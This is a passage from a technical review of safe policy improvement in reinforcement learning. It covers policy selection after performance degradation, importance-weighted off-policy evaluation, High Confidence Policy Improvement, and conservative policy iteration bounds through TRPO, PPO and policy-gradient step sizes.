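| One-legged hopping (Hopper) | 0.23 |
| Four-legged walking (Ant) | 0.30 |
| Two-legged running (HalfCheetah) | 0.32 |
| Two-legged walking (Walker2d) | 0.44 |

Degradation tended to be greater on the more complex tasks. It was worst early in training, before the learner had found any reliable improvement.

Software libraries commonly return the last policy, the policy with the best score in recent training episodes, or the one that did best in separate evaluation episodes run at intervals. Echevarrieta and colleagues scored each choice for accuracy, which is where the chosen policy falls between the worst one visited (0) and the best (1). They also measured efficiency, the fraction of the training time that had passed when the learner first had a policy at least as good as the chosen one. They split each run into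 an early, a learning and a converged phase, which gave 21 combinations of task and phase.

| Policy returned | Median accuracy of at least 0.75 | Median efficiency of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 20 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Best on training data | 20 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Best in separate evaluation | 21 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

In the typical run, the last policy therefore fell short of the best by at most a quarter of the range, except in the early phase of the Ant task, where its median accuracy was below 0.25. The policy that did best in separate evaluation stayed within a quarter of the range throughout. These gaps are smaller than the considerable deviations mentioned in the paper's abstract might suggest, but they can still matter because the scale starts at the worst policy visited, which is often close to random behaviour. If the worst policy scores 0, the best 100 and a trusted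 baseline 90, a final policy that scores 80 has an accuracy of 0.8 but is worse than keeping the baseline.

The difference is clearer in direct comparisons. Excluding ties, selecting by separate evaluation gave a better policy than taking the last one in 66% of comparisons when degradation was below 0.25, 95% when it was between 0.25 and 0.75, and 100% when it was above 0.75. It gave a better policy than the training-data rule in 75%, 88% and 92% of comparisons over the same three ranges.

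Training scores are misleading because they average over recent episodes, which come from several different policies and include random exploration. The averaged curve is smoother than the true one and often keeps rising while performance drops, or shows the drop late, so an operator watching it could miss important declines.

Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend evaluating policies separately from learning, with a limit on the resources used. After each update, the program checks whether another evaluation would keep the total resources used for evaluation to no more than 20% of those used for learning. If so, it runs the current policy for five episodes, always from the same five starting states, and saves the policy if its average is the highest so far. This method evaluates nearly every policy on simple tasks but only some on harder ones.

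Five episodes seem very few after the sample sizes above. Still, the ranking of policies they produced had a correlation of between 0.84 and 0.98 with the ranking from 500 starting states, depending on the task. The shared starting states remove some of the noise, and the policies in one training run range from nearly random to skilled, which makes most of them easy to rank. Telling two good policies apart is harder. Echevarrieta and colleagues also chose the five episodes and the 20% limit because they gave the highest accuracy in these same experiments, so the results may be slightly flattering. (They tuned the training-data rule in the same way, which keeps the comparison between the two fairly even.)

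On a live system, the rule discards a bad policy only after that policy has controlled the real equipment. The method of Dasagi and colleagues has the same limitation.

### Judging a policy without running it

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's performance from data that another policy produced. The simplest method is *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have made more likely. The weight of a run is a product over its steps:

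w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) / π_old(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. If the old policy took an action 25% of the time and the new one would take it 50% of the time, that step multiplies the run's weight by 2. The plant's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the weight can be computed without a model of the plant. Multiplying each run's total reward by its weight and averaging gives an estimate of the new policy's expected reward that is correct on average.

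It can still be useless, because the weights vary so much. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that if the average squared factor at each step is at most M, the average squared weight after k steps is at most Mᵏ. With M = 1.1 at every step, the average squared weight after 100 steps is

1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800

although the average weight is still 1. As a rough guide, 100,000 recorded runs then contain about as much information as seven runs of the new policy itself.

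A modest change of policy can produce a value of 1.1. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first 66% of the time. A recorded run with 50 of each action has a weight of about 0.005. A run with 66 of the first action, which is typical of the new policy, has a weight of about 180, but the old policy produces that many or more only about once in a thousand runs. Most recorded runs therefore barely affect the estimate, which depends mainly on whether the data include a few rare ones. A small dataset will usually include none of them, and the estimate is then too low. A small dataset that does include one can make the new policy look far better than it is.

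*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some additional assumptions, the variance must grow at least exponentially with the number of steps. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) points out that with continuous actions, the variance can be infinite after a single step. This happens, for example, if both policies add normally distributed noise to the same command, with a standard deviation of 1 for the old policy and 1.5 for the new one.

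Importance weighting is less noisy when each run has only one decision, such as choosing an item to show a visitor, because the weight then has only one factor. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses it in such problems to decide when a new model may go into service. The weight is still noisy if the old policy rarely chose the item.

For longer problems, a *doubly robust* estimate first predicts the reward with a learned model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares it with plain weighting on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The learner accepted a new policy only if it cautiously estimated that the policy would perform better than the current one. With plain weighting, it could not accept policies that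 differed much from the current one. The doubly robust estimate led to much larger improvements.

In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) estimate a policy's value entirely from models. They build many models from random resamples of the data and take a low value among the resulting estimates. This needs less data but loses the strict guarantee, because all the models may be wrong in the same way.

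### High Confidence Policy Improvement

Importance weighting can still support a strict rule for accepting a policy if the rule accounts for the noise. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum performance, usually an estimate of the current policy's performance, and an error probability δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ.

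The algorithm first splits the recorded runs into a training set (one fifth) and a test set (four fifths). It uses the training set to find a single candidate, the policy with the highest predicted performance among those likely to pass the test. It then computes a lower confidence bound for that candidate on the test set. If the bound is at least the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in service.

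Splitting the data removes selection bias. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data and returned either one that passed, its error probability could reach 2δ, and a search over thousands of policies would make the test nearly worthless. With the split, the algorithm can search as many policies as needed, because it runs only one candidate on the test data. A candidate that looked good by chance during the search would have to get lucky again on the test data to pass.

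A search on little data still tends to find candidate policies that later fail. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm can restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the new policy gets half the weight and the old one takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture takes that action between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses the weight by repeatedly holding back part of the training data.

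The strictest of their three lower bounds is

average of min(Xᵢ, c) − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Xᵢ is the weighted return of test run i, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1 before weighting. The cap c keeps a few very large weights from dominating the average, and s is the standard deviation of the capped values. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid, but a low cap discards much of the evidence for a policy that differs from the old one. A high cap makes the last term larger. With δ = 0.05 and c = 10, that term is about 0.12 for 700 test runs. For 40 runs it is about 2.2, which exceeds the highest possible return of 1.

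The second bound uses Student's t-test, which assumes the average is normally distributed. The third uses the *bootstrap*, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data. Both are tighter, but their true error rate can exceed δ. In a check on a skewed distribution like that of weighted returns, the strict bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials at each sample size, while the bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended.

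Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid, on Mountain Car and on an advertising task built with data from a Fortune 20 company, with δ set to 0.05. On Mountain Car with the strict bound, the method never changed the policy when it had data from only 50 runs. It found an improvement with 900 runs, or with 400 using the restricted search, and all three bounds led to an optimal policy with 5,000. A version that repeatedly collects new data could find improvements with as few as 50 runs using the bootstrap. Even with the looser bounds, wrong acceptances never occurred on the grid or the advertising task and stayed below 0.6% on Mountain Car, so in these simulations the method was more cautious than δ required.

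Several hundred runs is a modest number for a website, but a plant that completes one run a day needs more than a year to collect them. The method also requires the probability with which the old policy took each recorded action, as Papini notes. As with SPIBB, a deterministic old policy is an obstacle, because a new policy that uses actions the old one never took gets a score that is too low. This errs on the side of safety but makes improvement hard to prove. Laroche and colleagues included the t-test version in their comparisons with SPIBB and set its error probability to values such as 0.9 and 1, which correspond to 10% and zero confidence. Stricter settings would presumably have returned the baseline too often.

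### What the guarantee covers

High Confidence Policy Improvement is an early example of a *Seldonian* algorithm, a class that Philip Thomas and others later named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Papini gives the general condition:

P(g(f(D)) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, f is the learning algorithm, and g measures whether f's output is acceptable. For safety relative to a baseline, g is the new policy's performance minus the baseline's, but in another application it could measure a classifier's fairness. The framework makes the algorithm's designer responsible for meeting the condition, so the user doesn't have to build every precaution into the reward. Papini treats monotonic improvement as the online form of this idea, with the current policy as the baseline at every update.

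The guarantee is useful only if the test also accepts good policies reasonably often, because an algorithm that never finds a solution also satisfies it. Even when δ is 0.05, far more than 5% of accepted policies can be bad. Suppose 90% of candidates are slightly worse than the baseline and pass 5% of the time, while the good ones pass half the time. Of 1,000 candidates, 45 bad ones and 50 good ones pass, so almost half of the adopted policies are bad. This is the same base-rate problem as in A/B testing. Errors in the experiments above were much rarer than δ allows, so this example is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

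### Drift and repeated tests

The guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues say that it is only approximate if the environment drifts, and that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason. If a learner needs a year of data to pass a test, some of that data will come from conditions that no longer hold. Adding older records tightens the confidence bound without correcting for the drift. Thomas and colleagues also use this point to defend the less strict bounds that assume a normal distribution, since that assumption may be a minor error compared with assuming a constant environment. Alternating between the two policies protects against drift that affects both equally, but it requires running the new policy before it has passed the test.

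Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee, as it does any guarantee that covers one update at a time. In the version that collects new data, which Thomas and colleagues call Daedalus, the guarantee applies to each round separately, so the probability of at least one wrong acceptance over k rounds can be as high as kδ. (The paper prints min{1, 2δ}, apparently a misprint.) Daedalus also keeps the minimum acceptable performance fixed at the initial policy's level, so a later policy can pass even if it is worse than the one it replaces.

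In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used a variant that keeps its old test data, because a growing test set makes the bounds much tighter. But the old test results influenced which policy ran next, and therefore which candidates came later, so the test data are no longer independent of the candidates. The researchers expect the effect to be small, but strictly, the guarantee for this variant holds only until the first change of policy.

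Dividing a total error probability among all updates restores a guarantee for the whole sequence, but it makes late improvements hard to detect. If the schedule allows the 100th update an error probability of 0.000003, a number of runs that would give 80% power at a significance level of 0.05 gives only about 2% power. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) raises this objection and proposes limiting the false discovery rate instead. Each test's significance level then depends on earlier results, and successful tests allow later ones to use higher levels.

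*A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (2017) combines online false discovery rate (FDR) control with bandit learning, so that each experiment compares several versions and shifts traffic towards the promising ones. *SAFFRON* (2018), which presents another method for online FDR control, gives an example of why such control is needed. In a hypothetical week, a company runs 1,000 tests at the 5% level and makes 80 discoveries, of which 50 are false.

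Limiting the share of false discoveries is a weak safeguard for policy updates, because one of the permitted errors might wreck the equipment. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* argues against this approach even for ordinary product experiments, because with about 70% of effects null, false discoveries are already too common and a more permissive rule adds more. The paper covers experiments that track many metrics at once. With 20 independent metrics and no real effects, testing each at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

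*SNPL* (2025) applies the confidence-bound approach to several metrics. It narrows down a set of candidate policies, then computes a lower bound on each remaining candidate's change in every protected metric. Among the candidates that pass on every metric, it picks the one with the best estimated performance on the main goal. If none passes, it keeps the baseline. It adds random noise during the narrowing, so that the choice of candidates depends only weakly on any one record, and widens the bounds to cover the remaining dependence. It therefore doesn't set aside a separate test set. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit.

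## Limiting each update so that performance cannot fall

A test can reject a bad policy only after enough data have come in, which may take years on a slow system. An alternative is to limit how much each update can change the policy. If a new policy behaves almost like the old one, it visits almost the same states, so data collected under the old policy describe the new one almost correctly. Guaranteeing an improvement this way requires knowing how small the change must be.

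### How far the states can shift

By the performance difference lemma, the change in J depends on the new policy's advantages, averaged over the states the new policy visits. But the learner can only average them over the states the old policy visits. Call this average 𝔸. The error from using 𝔸 depends on how much the two state distributions differ, which depends on how much the policies differ.

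The distance D between two policies is the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities in each state, averaged over the states the old policy visits. D is 0 if the policies always agree and 2 if they never choose the same action. If the new policy changes 5% of a deterministic policy's decisions, D is 0.1.

Metelli and colleagues prove that the state distributions can differ by at most γ/(1 − γ) times D. Let X be the total difference between the two distributions, again ignoring signs. Both policies start from the same states, so X can come from only two sources. Differences that already exist carry over to the next step, which contributes at most γX, because moving two distributions forward under the same policy can't push them further apart. The policies may also act differently in the same state, which contributes at most γD. So

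X ≤ γX + γD, which gives X ≤ γD / (1 − γ)

The size of this shift limits how much it can lower performance. Let the *span* be the difference between the highest and lowest expected advantage of the new policy's actions across states. Each distribution adds up to 1, so the new policy moves X/2 of its time from some states to others. At worst, all of that time moves from the state with the highest expected advantage to the one with the lowest, which lowers the average advantage by X/2 times the span.

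In the earlier example with states A and B, the share of time in A fell from 99% to 50%, so X/2 was 0.49. The advantages were 0.1 and −1, a span of 1.1. Subtracting 0.49 × 1.1 from the learner's estimate of 0.089 gives −0.45, which is exactly the true average. The worst case is exact here because, with only two states, all the time lost from A had to go to B.

Putting the two steps into the lemma gives

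J(new) − J(old) ≥ 𝔸/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ)² × D × span/2

The first term is the gain predicted from the old policy's data, and the second is a penalty for everything those data might not capture. The learner can estimate 𝔸 and D in the states it visits, but the span covers all states, including those it has never visited.

### Mixing in a little of the greedy policy

Kakade and Langford keep the change small by mixing. Their conservative policy iteration replaces the old policy with

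new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × greedy policy

Mixing multiplies the average advantage, the distance and the span by α. The predicted gain contains one of these quantities and the penalty contains two, so the inequality becomes

J(new) − J(old) ≥ α𝔸/(1 − γ) − α² × γ/(1 − γ)² × D × span/2

where 𝔸, D and the span now describe the full greedy policy. If 𝔸 is positive, the guaranteed gain first rises with α, peaks at

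α* = (1 − γ)𝔸 / (γ × D × span)

and is back at zero at twice that value. At the peak, it equals 𝔸²/(2γ × D × span).

Suppose γ = 0.9, 𝔸 = 0.05, D = 1 and the span is 0.5.

| α | Predicted gain | Penalty | Guaranteed change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00002 | +0.0005 |
| 0.011 | 0.0056 | 0.0028 | +0.0028 |
| 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.225 | −0.175 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 22.5 | −22 |

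The best α is about 0.011, and the full greedy step has no guarantee. The worst case of −22 is too pessimistic, because if rewards lie between 0 and 1, J can't be higher than 10 and so can't fall by 22. The formula overshoots because it allows X to reach 9, although two distributions can never differ by more than 2. Capping X at 2 changes the worst case to −4.5, which still allows the full step to lower performance.

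A small α works because an advantage measures the effect of taking one new action and then returning to the old policy. With α = 0.011, the system follows the greedy policy about once in 90 steps. By the next greedy action, discounting has cut the weight of the rewards to less than a ten-thousandth, so what follows each greedy action is almost exactly the return to the old policy on which the advantage is based. With α = 1, the system never returns to the old policy.

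Mixing also allows the greedy policy to make some mistakes. Kakade and Langford point out that a full step is certain to improve performance only if the new policy chooses a better action in every state. A small enough step requires only a positive policy advantage 𝔸, so the greedy policy can choose worse actions in some states as long as its gains in others outweigh the losses.

Kakade and Langford use a more cautious α than the one in the table, because they assume the worst possible values for the distance and the span. In the example, those would be 2 and 20 instead of 1 and 0.5. The step would shrink to 0.00014 and the guaranteed gain to 0.000035, both 80 times smaller. If 𝔸 stayed at 0.05 and the policy were updated once a day, raising J by 1 would take at most 360 updates (about a year) with the measured values and 28,800 (about 79 years) with the worst-case ones.

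### One mixing rate or many

Metelli and colleagues call their three methods safe policy iteration. Each method chooses the update with the largest guaranteed gain in performance, but they differ in how finely they can mix the current policy with a new one.

The first variant uses a single α for all states, as in the table, and takes the full step if α* is above 1. As the policy gets closer to its greedy target, the distance and the span shrink, so the steps grow longer. With exact values, this variant reaches the best policy after a finite number of updates if the best policy is unique and every policy visits every state. Conservative policy iteration only approaches the best policy, because its α is always below 1.

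The greedy policy isn't always the best target for this variant, because a policy with a slightly smaller average advantage may allow a larger guaranteed gain if it is much closer to the current policy. When the values are noisy, the greedy target can also keep changing, which keeps it far from the current policy and the steps short. Metelli and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the previous target whenever it offers the larger guaranteed gain.

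The second variant has a separate α for each state. It sets α to zero wherever the target policy has a negative advantage, so it doesn't have to accept a loss in one state to get a gain in another. Optimising the inequality above over so many rates would be too hard, so Metelli and colleagues use a looser one:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ 𝔸/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ)² × M² × Q_max/2

𝔸 is the average advantage of the new, mixed policy, M is the largest distance between the old and new policies in any single state, and Q_max is the highest action value. The penalty depends only on the state where the policy changes most, so the policy can change by up to M in every other state without increasing the penalty. The algorithm therefore only has to find the best M and then, in each state with a positive advantage, move the policy as far towards the target as M allows.

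The third variant, new in the 2021 paper, has a separate rate for each action in each state. Within a state, it moves probability from the lowest-valued actions to the highest-valued ones. In an example with five actions and M = 0.4, it takes 0.1 from each of two weaker actions and adds 0.2 to the best one. With only two actions, any probability taken from one goes to the other, so this variant is identical to the second.

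All three stop when they can no longer guarantee an improvement. With exact values, this happens when no available target has a positive average advantage or, for the finer variants, when the best M is zero. With estimates, the learner subtracts the largest likely error from 𝔸 before calculating the step. If the estimate is 0.05 and may be off by up to 0.02, it uses 0.03. In the example above, this cuts the guaranteed gain from 0.0028 to 0.001. An error of 0.05 would stop learning.

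The span is harder to estimate than 𝔸 because it depends on the most extreme states, so a learner needs very many samples. The versions that learn from samples therefore go back to using its worst possible value. In the example, if in at least one state the greedy policy never agrees with the old one, the guaranteed gain falls to about 0.00001, which removes most of the advantage over Kakade and Langford's formula.

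Collecting the samples is also a problem on a live system. To choose its target, the learner follows the current policy to some state and then takes an action chosen uniformly at random. The two finer variants start many runs from every state and try every action there. An operator can't start a cooling plant from every state and shouldn't let the learner take random actions on it. The guarantee covers only the policies that the learner adopts, not the random actions it takes to find them.

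### Chain walk, prison and Blackjack

Metelli and colleagues tested the methods on three small simulated problems. In one, the chain walk, the learner moves left or right along a row of states. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the wrong way. The learner earns 1 whenever it enters one of two particular states.

With 50 states and exact values, ordinary policy iteration found the best policy in a single update. Safe policy iteration with one α took 44 updates, and the two finer variants took more than 100 because they rely on the looser inequality. When the single-α variant also used the looser inequality, it needed almost 300. Conservative policy iteration improved far more slowly than any of them. The cautious methods had no advantage here because a greedy update on exact values cannot lower performance.

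The next test used estimated values on a chain of four states, with γ = 0.5 and the sample sizes required by the theory. The best possible score was 1.8. The table gives averages over ten runs, where ε is the learner's error tolerance.

| ε | Method | Updates before stopping | Final score | Steps of data per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Conservative policy iteration | 262 | 1.59 | 1.9 million |
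| 0.05 | Safe, one α | 16.5 | 1.60 | 1.9 million |
| 0.05 | Safe, one α per state | 15 | 1.80 | 13.3 million |
| 0.125 | Conservative policy iteration | 82 | 1.27 | 260,000 |
| 0.125 | Safe, one α | 21 | 1.29 | 260,000 |
| 0.125 | Safe, one α per state | 28 | 1.80 | 1.7 million |

At the stricter tolerance, the tighter method needed about a sixteenth as many updates as conservative policy iteration. But both stopped well short of the best policy, because the average advantage had become too small to distinguish from error. Only the per-state variant reached 1.8, and it needed about seven times as much data per update.

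These amounts of data are very large for a problem with four states and two actions. At one step every five minutes, as at the chiller plants, collecting even the smallest amount in the table for one update would take two and a half years.

A third test gave the learners features known to make policy iteration oscillate on this chain. Policy iteration again switched between two equally poor policies. Both safe variants tested reached the best policy without performance falling at any point. Conservative policy iteration with α fixed at 0.5 did the same much faster, although no guarantee covers a step that long. Metelli and colleagues had found that value by trying four settings, which an operator can't easily do on a plant.

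The prison is a grid of 5 by 5 squares with walls around it and another in the middle. The learner has to avoid the walls, which carry a penalty, although random noise often moves it in the wrong direction. The sample size that the theory requires depends on the number of possible target policies, which is about 10¹⁵ here, so Metelli and colleagues used far smaller samples and, strictly, gave up the guarantee.

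Policy iteration oscillated considerably. Conservative policy iteration and the single-α variant improved slowly, the per-state variant did better, and the per-action variant reached the best policy with little variation. The comparison favors the per-state and per-action variants because they used 260,050 steps of data per update, while the others used 10,000. Conservative policy iteration with a fixed α of 0.05 again improved quickly, but it fluctuated slightly and ended a little lower than the per-action variant.

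The Blackjack test had 260 states and three actions, and the learner could choose its targets from only three policies. Policy iteration cycled among them, while conservative policy iteration and the single-α variant settled on a mixture of the three. The finer variants found better policies because they could follow different targets in different states. Giving the single-α variant the same freedom would take about 10⁷³ target policies. Metelli and colleagues set γ to only 0.8 in this test because a higher value would have made the penalty too severe.

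### From the inequality to TRPO and PPO

Mixing is awkward for neural networks because the system has to store every policy in the mixture. After 100 updates, it would be storing the starting policy and 100 greedy ones. John Schulman and colleagues avoided this in 2015 with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which adjusts the parameters of a single network and limits how much each update can change its behaviour.

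Like CPO, TRPO measures the change by the average KL divergence. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects this to the distance used above:

D ≤ √(2 × average KL divergence)

With this substitution, a limit on the KL divergence also limits D, and therefore the shift in states. Metelli and colleagues trace the substitution to earlier work on policy gradients and list TRPO among the methods that adopted it. Their paper prints ½ where the formula here has 2, but ½ gives the correct limit for half of D.

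For each update, TRPO runs the current policy and estimates the advantages. It then searches for the parameters that give the highest estimated 𝔸 while keeping the new policy's average KL divergence from the current policy at or below δ. To do this, it computes a step along the natural gradient and shortens it until the measured divergence is within δ and the estimated 𝔸 has increased.

The theory behind TRPO uses a penalty that grows as γ approaches 1 and depends on how much the policy changes in the state where it changes most. This penalty would have made the steps very small, so Schulman and colleagues replaced it with a fixed limit, which removes the guarantee. They also replaced the largest divergence in any state with the average, which a learner can estimate from samples. This second replacement does little harm, because the later inequality from Metelli and colleagues also uses an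 average distance.

A common setting is δ = 0.01. With γ = 0.99, D can then be as high as 0.14, and the inequality becomes

J(new) − J(old) ≥ 100 × 𝔸 − 700 × span

The right-hand side is positive only if the average advantage is more than seven times the span. This is impossible if the new policy fails to improve on the old one in even one state, because the average then can't exceed the span. If 𝔸 is a tenth of the span, a guarantee requires a δ of about 0.000002, which is 5,000 times smaller than the usual setting.

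Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, is simpler still. For each recorded action, it computes the ratio r between the action's probability under the new policy and under the old one. It then maximises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

where A is the estimated advantage and clip(r) is r restricted to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the old policy took an action 40% of the time and its advantage is positive. Raising its probability to 48% improves the score, and raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 32% adds nothing.

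Clipping removes any gain in the objective from moving the policy further, but it doesn't prevent the policy from moving further. A network uses the same parameters for many states, so an update that improves one state can push the ratio in another well outside the range. Even if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, D could be as high as 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the average advantage would then have to be almost ten times the span to guarantee that performance doesn't fall.

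Both methods also rely on a network's estimates of the advantages. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, point out that the theory of conservative updates requires accurate values for essentially every state and action. A learner can estimate these values accurately for a table with a few hundred entries, but not for a robot with continuous sensor readings.

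Performance can still fall under these methods, as it did in the PPO runs that Echevarrieta and colleagues measured. *Cautious Policy Programming* (Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara, 2021) describes TRPO-style trust regions as often too optimistic and easily upset by noise and errors. It also cites a finding that the trust region alone doesn't explain why these algorithms learn well, and that much depends on small tricks in the code. This evidence shows that an operator can't treat PPO's clipping as a safety guarantee. It doesn't show that the limits are useless, which would require comparing the same algorithms with and without them.

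### Are the bounds too loose to use?

Following the theory exactly produces tiny steps, so taking useful ones means giving up its guarantee. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to the whole line of work since conservative policy iteration. They say that its inequalities are mostly of theoretical value, because using them requires searching all states and actions for extreme values, and that researchers have applied them only to small problems. They mention a test on balancing a pole on a cart, one of the simplest standard control tasks, in which a method with guaranteed steps could not match Adam, a standard optimiser with no guarantee.

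Tighter inequalities allow longer steps, up to a limit. In the example above, using measured distances and spans made the guaranteed step 80 times longer. However, Kakade and Langford note that there is a two-state problem for which their sharpest inequality is exact for every α. Any formula that uses only the same quantities must also hold for that problem, so it can't be tighter. To take still longer steps safely, a learner needs to know more about its problem or restrict the kinds of policy it uses.

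Zhu and colleagues restrict the policies. Their learner receives a bonus at every step for keeping its actions varied, with weight τ, and pays a penalty for departing from its previous policy, with weight σ. For learners of this kind, an earlier theorem limits how much two successive policies can differ. In any state, half the distance between them is at most

√(1 − e^(−4B − 2C))

C depends on the size of the rewards, B depends on the errors in the values, and both shrink as the two weights grow. The learner can calculate C from its settings, so it doesn't have to search all states for the largest change. Cautious policy programming uses this limit to decide how much of the new policy to mix into the old one.

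If rewards are at most 1, γ is 0.9, both weights are 50 and the values are exact, the limit is 0.17 at the third update and 0.05 at the 30th. If the values may be wrong by up to 1, the limit at the 30th update is 0.57, nearly all of it from the errors. Zhu and colleagues set B to zero to simplify the derivation, and acknowledge that a sensible error limit is hard to choose for large problems. They also add heuristics to make the method work with deep networks. They report that it can trade performance against stability on simple control tasks and Atari games, which is a weaker claim than guaranteed improvement.

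### Guarantees when the values are wrong

None of these inequalities protects a learner that has a wrong value for 𝔸. In Bertsekas's two-state example, the fitted values made leaving look better than staying by about 8, although the true advantage of leaving was about −1.9. A cautious learner with those fitted values would calculate a guaranteed gain and start mixing in the worse policy, but it would actually lose performance, only more slowly than a greedy learner.

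Reliable policy iteration, the method from *Reliable Critics* that keeps a rising floor under performance, tackles this problem in the evaluation step. In the two-state example, the estimates for the two states are w and 2w. Under the policy of staying, they can't exceed what one more step would justify, which in state 2 requires

2w ≤ 0.9w

so w can't be above zero. Since the estimates also can't fall, a learner that starts from w = 0 has to stay there. Staying then looks better than leaving, by 1 to 0, and the learner keeps the best policy instead of cycling. The floor is of little use as a safety certificate, though, because it remains at 0 while the policy actually earns about 10.

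Eshwar and colleagues have since revised and extended this work. Their new algorithm, conservative reliable policy iteration, evaluates policies in the same way but mixes in only a fraction α of the greedy policy. To choose α, they extend the performance difference lemma to estimated values. This adds a term for how far the estimates are from satisfying the equation that true values obey. If the estimates are exact, the term is zero and the guarantee is the same as in safe policy iteration.

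When values are inexact, the guarantee compares the new policy's true performance with the estimate for the old one, so true performance can still fall, as it can under the original method. Eshwar and colleagues say they would prefer a guarantee against the old policy's true value, but that value can't be computed exactly from approximate values.

They also prove that performance approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/k after k updates, until it is within a certain margin. The proof assumes that the best permitted estimate is always within some ε of the truth. The margin is more than 500 when, for example, γ = 0.9, rewards are at most 1, ε is 0.001, and the policies always spend at least 1% of their time on each state and action the best policy uses. J can't be higher than 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

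The experiments are more encouraging. In one, a simulated shop can stock up to 49 items and decides each day how many to order, paying 5 per item and selling at 10. The problem has 2,500 combinations of stock and order, which the algorithms represented with 75 random features. Over 100 runs, reliable policy iteration learned fastest and had the best average final performance. Conservative and safe policy iteration estimated the values more accurately but ended up with worse policies. The new conservative version was competitive, though its results varied more, and in some runs it beat the greedy one.

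On a 50-state chain walk, reliable policy iteration came first again and its conservative version was close behind. The choice of features made a large difference, so Eshwar and colleagues tried ten random feature sets and reported each algorithm's results on its best set. This treats the algorithms equally, but it makes all of them look better than they would with a set chosen in advance. In both tests, the learners also had a complete model of the system, which operators of real plants lack.

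The version for neural networks learns from samples. Eshwar and colleagues added the method's evaluation step to DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and compared the two on five simulated robots with five runs each. The modified version scored higher at the end of training:

| Task | DDPG | With reliable evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping | 258 ± 10 | 271 ± 2 |
| Two-legged running | 565 ± 65 | 632 ± 50 |
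| Two-legged walking | 200 ± 34 | 320 ± 17 |
| Four-legged walking | 183 ± 8 | 208 ± 74 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. The two performed about equally on the fifth task, swimming. The clearest gain is in two-legged walking, while the difference in four-legged walking is well within the variation between runs. The estimates mostly stayed below the returns the robots earned, whereas plain DDPG often overestimated them.

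This version drops the condition that estimates can't fall and relaxes the penalty for breaking the other condition whenever at least 75% of recent samples meet it. The results therefore support using cautious value estimates to improve learning, but they don't test the guarantee.

Even the exact method may stop learning early. If the features allow no higher estimate that meets both conditions, the floor stops rising and the policy stops changing, however poor it is. Eshwar and colleagues defend this as a tradeoff for reliability. In their example, staying put gives a reward of −1 per step, while jumping gives −2 and leads to a state that gives −10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth −10 and jumping is worth −92. A learner that has never jumped may overestimate the value of jumping and try it, while reliable policy iteration may be unable to improve its estimates and so keep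 staying put. That is the right outcome if the starting policy is good, but a learner that starts with a bad policy may keep it for the same reason.

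## How large a step and how much data each update needs

Policy gradient methods, the simplest of which don't estimate values, move the policy's parameters along an estimate of the gradient of J rather than taking greedy steps. The operator therefore has to choose a step size and a batch size. Earlier results on a very simple task showed that a reasonable-looking choice could make three in four updates harmful. In 2017, Papini and colleagues worked out how to choose both so that each update very probably improves performance, and in 2022 they extended the method to more kinds of policy.

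The learner estimates the gradient from trial runs. For each run, it calculates how a small increase in each parameter would have changed the log-probability of the actions taken, and multiplies the result by the run's total reward. The average over the batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and this estimator is called REINFORCE. It relies on the randomness in the policy. If runs with randomly higher commands tended to score better, the estimated gradient points towards parameters that produce higher commands. A refinement, G(PO)MDP, credits each reward only to the actions that came before it, which usually makes the estimate less noisy.

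### A slope that changes slowly

Take a policy with one parameter, and let g be the slope of J at its current value. J is *smooth* if its slope can change by at most some constant L for each unit the parameter moves. After the parameter has moved a distance x uphill, the slope is still at least g − Lx. Adding up these slopes along the way gives a total gain of at least gx − Lx²/2. A step of size α moves the parameter by x = αg, so

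J(new) − J(old) ≥ αg² − (L/2)α²g²

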